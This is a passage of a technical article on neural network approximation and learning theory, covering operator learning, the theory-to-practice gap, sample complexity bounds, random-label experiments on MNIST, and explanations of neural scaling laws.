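|---|---|---|
| γ₁ + γ₂ + … is finite | at most a power of 1/ε, for every d | β > 1 |
| γ₁ + … + γ_d is at most of order ln d | polynomial in d and 1/ε | β ≥ 1 |
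| (γ₁ + … + γ_d)/d tends to 0 | not exponential in d or 1/ε | β > 0 |

Other quantities depend only on the part of f that involves all d inputs at once, and for these no weights help, however fast they decrease. Small weights shrink this part and the whole answer by the same factor. Novak and Woźniakowski measure the error relative to the error of always answering 0, so the problem remains as hard as before.

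Mixed smoothness can also give good rates for approximating whole functions. Barron mentions a method that reaches a root-mean-square error of order n^(−s) with n·(log n)^(d−1) coefficients, where d is the number of inputs and s is the number of derivatives in each variable. The method keeps the waves whose frequencies have a small product, counting a frequency of 0 as 1. These always include the 3^d waves whose frequencies are all −1, 0 or 1, which comes to 59,049 waves for ten inputs. Barron considers the method impractical for about ten or more inputs.

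### When the input is itself a function

In operator learning, a network maps one function to another, for example the initial state of a fluid to its state an hour later. The input has infinitely many coordinates. Useful theorems assume that successive coordinates shrink, but even under this assumption, smoothness of the target does not guarantee that a small network is sufficient.

Suppose that the j-th coordinate of the input lies between 0 and 1/j, and that the target function is real-valued, with values at any two inputs differing by at most the Euclidean distance between them. Consider the 2^m inputs whose first m coordinates are each either 0 or their maximum, and whose other coordinates are 0. These inputs are at least 1/m apart, so the function can have a separate cone of height 1/(2m) around each. Approximating every such function with an error below 1/(2m) therefore requires at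 least 2^m weights, if the weights depend continuously on the function. This is about a thousand weights for an error below 0.05 and 1.3 × 10^30 for an error below 0.005. About 1/ε coordinates matter at an error of order ε, so a number of weights exponential in the number of coordinates becomes exponential in 1/ε.

Lanthaler and Stuart call this growth the curse of parametric complexity, and proved it for several common architectures in *The Parametric Complexity of Operator Learning* (2023). *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) counts bits instead of parameters, which covers every activation function, and shows that the curse remains when the error is averaged over inputs. *Learned iterative networks* (2025) describes a similar result for data, that any method for learning general Lipschitz operators needs a number of examples exponential in a power of 1/ε.

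Lanthaler and Stuart also showed that networks can avoid the curse for Hamilton–Jacobi equations, which describe moving fronts and optimal control, among other things. The solution spreads along curves called characteristics, and each curve follows an ordinary differential equation for a position, a momentum and a value. The network can learn the flow of this equation, which is a function of only a few variables, and apply it at many points of the initial state. This works as long as the characteristics do not cross.

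*Multiple Neural Operators Achieve Near-Optimal Rates for Multi-Task Learning* (2026) describes two general ways to avoid needing a large network. One is to design the network to imitate a numerical method that already solves the equation. The other is to assume that the output depends holomorphically on the input, which is a much stronger condition than having derivatives of every order. Both have worked for single operators but are largely unexplored for networks that must learn many operators at once.

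### Do these assumptions restate the conclusion?

One can object that these theorems are circular. Siegel and Xu's class consists of averages of network units, so networks should be expected to approximate it well. Compositional sparsity is equivalent to having a fast algorithm, and a small network is such an algorithm. *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* argues that rates that do not depend on dimension reflect how small the function classes are.

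The objection is strongest for efficient computability. It is weaker for Barron's original theorem, because the Fourier moment is defined without reference to networks and can often be calculated from a formula. The theorem also shows more than that the class is small, since linear methods with fixed terms fail on the same class. The objection is also weaker for solutions of a known physical equation, because it takes a proof to get from the equation to a network. By the metric entropy bound, any assumption that makes small networks sufficient has to make the class small, so the strength of the objection depends on whether someone can verify the assumption without already having the network.

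Checking whether a target satisfies these assumptions is often possible with a formula or a simulation program, but much harder with data alone. Adding a wave with a tiny amplitude and an enormous frequency to a target barely changes any measurement, but it can raise the Fourier moment or a slope above any limit. Data can therefore refute a proposed limit on the slope, when two nearby inputs have very different outputs, but can never confirm one. The same problem arises for the dimension of the inputs, since some smooth curve passes through any finite set of points. Estimates of the intrinsic dimension from data rely on the assumption that the surface containing the inputs is not much more complicated than the sample suggests.

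It is easier to check whether some input variables matter more than others if one can query the target at chosen points, because changing one variable at a time shows which ones matter near those points. For a proposed decomposition, one can train a network whose connections match it and measure the network's error on new examples. A small error is direct evidence that the network works for this target and input distribution, even if the decomposition is not the true one.

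## What do the bounds say about networks trained on data?

The lower bounds on the number of weights W apply to any trained network that must be able to approximate every function in a class. But a network with enough weights can still fail, because it is trained on finitely many examples, which may not determine the target function. Some functions that a single hidden unit can compute exactly take exponentially many examples to learn with small uniform error. On real tasks, networks improve much faster than the worst-case rates for smooth functions suggest.

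### Learning smooth functions from noisy examples

Suppose a learner receives n examples, each consisting of a random point x in the unit cube and the value f(x) plus random noise. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, determined the smallest error that any method can guarantee. For functions of smoothness r, the mean squared error is at best of order

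n^(−2r/(2r+d)).

The uniform error is at best of order (ln n / n)^(r/(2r+d)). The exponent already appears in Stone (1980), *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*.

The bump family explains the exponent. With N cells per axis, each cell contains about n/N^d examples, and its bump has a height of order N^(−r). Averaging the examples in a cell reduces the noise to order √(N^d/n). Once N^(2r+d) reaches n, the bump is no higher than this noise, and the learner cannot reliably determine whether it points up or down. At this N, the learner gets a fixed fraction of the signs wrong on average, so its mean squared error is of order N^(−2r), which is the rate above.

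For Lipschitz functions of twenty inputs, the exponent in Stone's rate is 2/22, so halving the squared error takes 2^11 = 2,048 times as many examples. For 784 inputs, the number of pixels in a small image, it takes 2^393 times as many. Extra weights don't help, because the limit comes from the information in the examples. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2025) notes that since Stone's rate is optimal, only further assumptions about the structure of the target can improve it.

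### Small networks that examples cannot identify

A small network has few weights to determine, so one might expect a few examples to be enough. For uniform error this is wrong, as a single ReLU unit shows. Choose a corner y of the cube and let s(x) = |x₁ − y₁| + … + |x_d − y_d|. Inside the cube, each term is either x_i or 1 − x_i, so s is linear, and the function

f(x) = σ(1 − 2s(x))

is a network with one hidden unit and d + 3 weights. It equals 1 at the corner y and 0 wherever s(x) is at least ½. Each corner has its own function of this kind, and no two of them are nonzero at the same point.

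If a learner asks for the target's value at fewer than 2^d points and receives 0 every time, it has missed the region around at least one corner. It therefore cannot distinguish that corner's function f from −f, and its uniform error is at least 1 for one of them. With a hundred inputs, a network with 103 weights can compute the target exactly, but finding those weights can take 1.3 × 10^30 examples, even if the examples are noise-free and the learner chooses the points. Choosing the points at random helps little, because 2^(d−1) points still miss the region around a randomly chosen corner at least half the time.

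Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*, proved a general result of this kind. For a given α, their class contains the functions that ReLU networks with W nonzero weights approximate to within W^(−α), for every W. Suppose that the networks have bounded weights and at most L hidden layers, where L is at least 2. The best uniform error that any method can guarantee from m noise-free examples then falls like m^(−β), with

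β = (1/d) · α/(α + ⌊(L + 1)/2⌋).

However large α is, β stays below 1/d, so reaching an error of ε takes at least on the order of ε^(−d) examples. With twenty inputs, two hidden layers and α = 9, halving the error takes 8% more weights but about 4.9 million times as many examples. If the depth can grow without limit, no positive β is possible.

The name "theory-to-practice gap" comes from an earlier experimental study by Adcock and Dexter, who found that common training methods do not reach the theoretical approximation rates. Grohs and Voigtlaender note that polynomials have no such gap for the usual smoothness classes, where the number of examples needed to find a good polynomial is of the same order as the number of its coefficients.

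*Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) gives a short proof that also covers average errors. The proof places a cube of side m^(−1/d)/2 around each of the m sample points. These cubes fill at most 2^(−d) of the unit cube, so a random point y lies outside all of them with probability at least ½. When it does, a narrow bump around y fits between the sample points. The function is then 0 at every sample point whether the bump points up or down, so the learner cannot distinguish the two cases.

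Such a bump matters much less for the average error, because it fills only about 1/m of the cube. The argument therefore shows only that the root-mean-square error cannot fall faster than m^(−1/2 − 1/d), however large α is. For large d, this is close to m^(−1/2), the usual rate for random sampling. Grohs and Voigtlaender showed that some method comes close to m^(−1/2) when α is large. The number of examples it needs therefore grows at most roughly as the inverse square of the target average error, and this exponent does not grow with d.

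### How many examples for a given architecture?

Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, calculated how many examples are needed to learn the functions computed by fixed architectures. One architecture has 15 inputs, six hidden layers of 45 units, and 11,116 weights, each between −2 and 2. To achieve a uniform error of 1/1024 on every function this architecture can compute, any learning method needs at least 2^120 · 45^75 examples, or about 1.3 × 10^160.

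The number is so large partly because these functions can take enormous values. If every weight is 2, the output exceeds 10^13 at one corner of the cube, and an error of 1/1024 is less than one part in 10^16 of that output. The theorem gives no useful bound once the permitted error exceeds about 4.6 × 10^7, only about three millionths of the largest output, so it leaves open how many examples are needed for moderate relative accuracy. The difficulty can also arise for targets that never exceed 1, as the functions at the corners of the cube show.

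In 8,640 runs, Berner and colleagues also trained networks to imitate randomly chosen networks with one or three inputs. The largest error was clearly above the average error. For one single-input target and 100 training examples, the root-mean-square error was 0.00039 but the largest error was 0.0027, because the target had spikes between the examples.

The activation function can matter here too. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that ReLU networks fitted by least squares can suffer from the curse of dimensionality in uniform error, although ReLU networks achieve optimal rates for average error on various tasks. Smooth activations can mitigate the problem when the target is a composition of functions with few variables. This is consistent with the theory-to-practice gap, which concerns learning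 when the only information given about the target in advance is that a small network approximates it well.

A counting argument shows why average errors are easier to control than worst-case errors. Suppose the target is one of the networks with 11,116 weights of 16 bits each, so there are at most 2^177,856 candidates. Call a candidate bad if it differs from the target on more than 1% of inputs. A bad candidate agrees with the target at all n random points with probability at most 0.99^n. Adding up these probabilities shows that 12.3 million noise-free examples rule out all bad candidates with probability above 99%. Any candidate that fits all the examples is then correct on at least 99% of inputs, but its errors on the remaining 1% may be large.

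The number of examples in this argument is proportional to the number of stored bits and does not otherwise depend on d. The argument gives no practical way to find a network that fits the examples, and no efficient way exists for the cryptographic functions described earlier. The argument also gives no useful guarantee for networks that store many more bits than the examples contain, because many different networks then fit the data and the result depends on which one training produces.

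*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) compares how fast the gap between training error and error on new data shrinks for two kinds of solution, given n training examples with d inputs each. At minima flat enough for gradient descent to remain there, the gap can shrink as slowly as n^(−2/(d+1)). For solutions that keep the weights small, it shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/4) for every d. With twenty inputs, halving the gap can therefore take over 1,400 times as many examples at the flat minima, but only about 16 times as many for the small-weight solutions.

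### True labels and random labels

Ni and colleagues tested whether fitting a real task is easier than fitting arbitrary answers. They used the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each. The images kept their true labels in one condition, while in the other each image received a label drawn at random from the ten digits.

The ReLU networks had two to eight hidden layers of 4 to 512 units and trained for 200 passes through the data. For each layout and each of three random seeds, the researchers kept the optimiser and learning rate with the highest final training accuracy, then took the median over the seeds. The table gives the best layout within each limit on the number of weights:

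| Weights, at most | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 87.5% | 11.7% |
| 20,000 | 94.9% | 18.2% |
| 100,000 | 98.0% | 47.6% |
| 500,000 | 98.6% | 100.0% |

The two columns measure different things. Training accuracy is the share of correct answers on the images used for training, which a network can raise by memorising them. Test accuracy is the share on 10,000 other images, so it shows whether what the network learned applies to new images. Random labels follow no rule, so any method would get about 10% of new ones right, and only training accuracy is informative for them. On true labels, training accuracy is normally at least as high as test accuracy, so comparing training accuracy in both conditions would probably show an even larger difference at 5,000 weights.

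The random labels contain about 199,000 bits. A network with 5,000 weights of 32 bits stores at most 160,000 bits, so it cannot fit all the labels for a typical random assignment, however it is trained. The network with 100,000 weights had more than enough bits but fitted fewer than half of the labels, perhaps because training failed to find better weights. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks with up to 500,000 spline coefficients reached only 19.4% accuracy on the random labels but 97.3% on new images with true labels, so a model can learn to recognise digits well without being able to memorise arbitrary labels in the same training time.

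The digit labels are therefore far from arbitrary. But the result covers only images from the same source as the training images. It does not show that the network approximates anything well elsewhere in the 784-dimensional cube, where most points look like random noise.

### Scaling laws

As the number of parameters W grows, the test loss of networks trained on plenty of data often falls like W^(−α) over several orders of magnitude. If the data contain noise, this applies to the part of the loss that a better model could remove. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, quote exponents of about 0.076 for language models and about 0.5 for image classification.

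These exponents are much larger than those in the worst-case bounds for smooth functions. For Lipschitz functions with continuous weight selection, the worst-case error falls like W^(−1/d). With 784 inputs, a thousand times as many weights would reduce it by less than 1%. With an exponent of 0.076, the same increase cuts the loss by 41%, and with an exponent of 0.5, it cuts the loss by 97%.

These measurements do not test the theorems, because a scaling law describes the average loss on one target and one distribution of inputs, while the theorems concern the error on the hardest function in a class. Rapid improvement on one target is compatible with the bounds, and slow improvement could also result from too little data or poor training.

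Sharma and Kaplan explained the exponents by the dimension of the data. In their version of the manifold assumption, a network maps its inputs to a k-dimensional surface and divides this surface into about W pieces, each with a width of order W^(−1/k). On each piece, a linear function approximates a smooth target with an error proportional to the square of the width, so the mean squared error is of order W^(−4/k) and α ≈ 4/k. This mean squared error is the square of the earlier rate W^(−r/d), with r = 2 and k in place of d. α can be larger if the target is simpler than a typical smooth function on the surface, so the prediction is that α is at least 4/k.

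*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to the number of training examples. It also distinguished these "resolution-limited" laws from "variance-limited" ones, which describe how the loss approaches its limit as either the number of weights or the amount of data grows while the other stays fixed.

Testing the prediction requires measuring k independently of the loss. Sharma and Kaplan took the outputs of the last hidden layer for many inputs and compared each output's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a k-dimensional surface, the ratio of the second distance to the first exceeds t with probability t^(−k). The median ratio is 1.41 for k = 2 but only 1.014 for k = 50, which makes large dimensions hard to measure. In their tests, the method was fairly accurate up to about k = 20.

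When networks were trained to imitate random networks that depended on 2 to 19 inputs, 4/α was close to the measured dimension. When the target was a sum of one function of three inputs and another of six, the exponent matched the dimension of the larger part instead of the total. For the language model GPT-2, 4/α ≈ 53 but the measured dimension was above 90, which satisfies the inequality but not the approximate equality. Within a single passage of 1,024 tokens, the measured dimension was only about 7, so a single number may not describe the data well.

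### Recent tests and rival explanations

Particle physics provides a test in which the true dimension is known. Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, trained networks to compute the squared amplitudes of particle collisions, which determine how likely each outcome is. A collision that produces q particles has k = 3q − 4 degrees of freedom. The table compares the predicted minimum 4/k with the measured exponent for the number of examples:

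| Particles produced | k | Predicted minimum | Measured exponent | 4 / measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quark, antiquark and Higgs boson | 5 | 0.8 | about 1.9 | about 2.1 |
| Two photons and two gluons | 8 | 0.5 | 0.94 | about 4.3 |

Both exponents satisfy the inequality, but they are about twice the minimum, so one cannot work out the dimension from them. For the second process, the measured exponent gave a correct estimate of about 17,000 examples to reach an error of 0.001, while the theoretical minimum would have given 560,000.

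For the first process, the exponent for the number of weights was 1.85 with 100,000 examples but only 0.60 with 100 examples. The value of 0.60 is below the predicted minimum because the lack of data soon stopped improvement. Across the eleven processes, the only outliers were the ones that produce two particles. Bahl and colleagues suggest that sharp peaks in these amplitudes violate the assumption that the target is nearly linear on each small piece.

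Other work infers the dimension from the exponent. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) measured a data exponent α of about 0.54 for models of molecules and concluded that the dimension is at least 4/α, or about 7.4. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses 2/α instead, which would halve every such estimate, and warns that its values are only orders of magnitude. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) also uses what it calls a toy theory to link small exponents to a high intrinsic dimension.

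Measuring the dimension directly can also mislead. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) studied networks that learn modular addition, or addition on a clock face. The data do not come from a surface of any dimension, but the standard estimators return plausible values for the dimension when the data are slightly perturbed.

For language, several rival accounts do not use a data surface. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) considers the surface explanation inapplicable to sequences of discrete tokens and obtains power laws from models trained on random walks on graphs. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues predict how the loss falls with the amount of text from two measurable properties: how quickly the correlation between two tokens declines with the distance between them, and how much easier the next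 token becomes to predict as the preceding context gets longer. Their formula has no adjustable parameters, and it closely matched the exponents of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models that they trained on two collections of text.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that changing the data or the architecture changes only the constant in front of the power law, and that the exponent for model size stays at about 1/3. The paper presents this as a hypothesis that still needs full verification. In the physics tests, the exponents clearly fell as the number of particles rose, but this does not rule out the hypothesis for language models. The physics networks predict numbers, whereas the hypothesis relies partly on the softmax function, which language models use to turn scores into probabilities. If the hypothesis is correct, the dimension of a language model's data cannot be inferred from the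 model's exponent.
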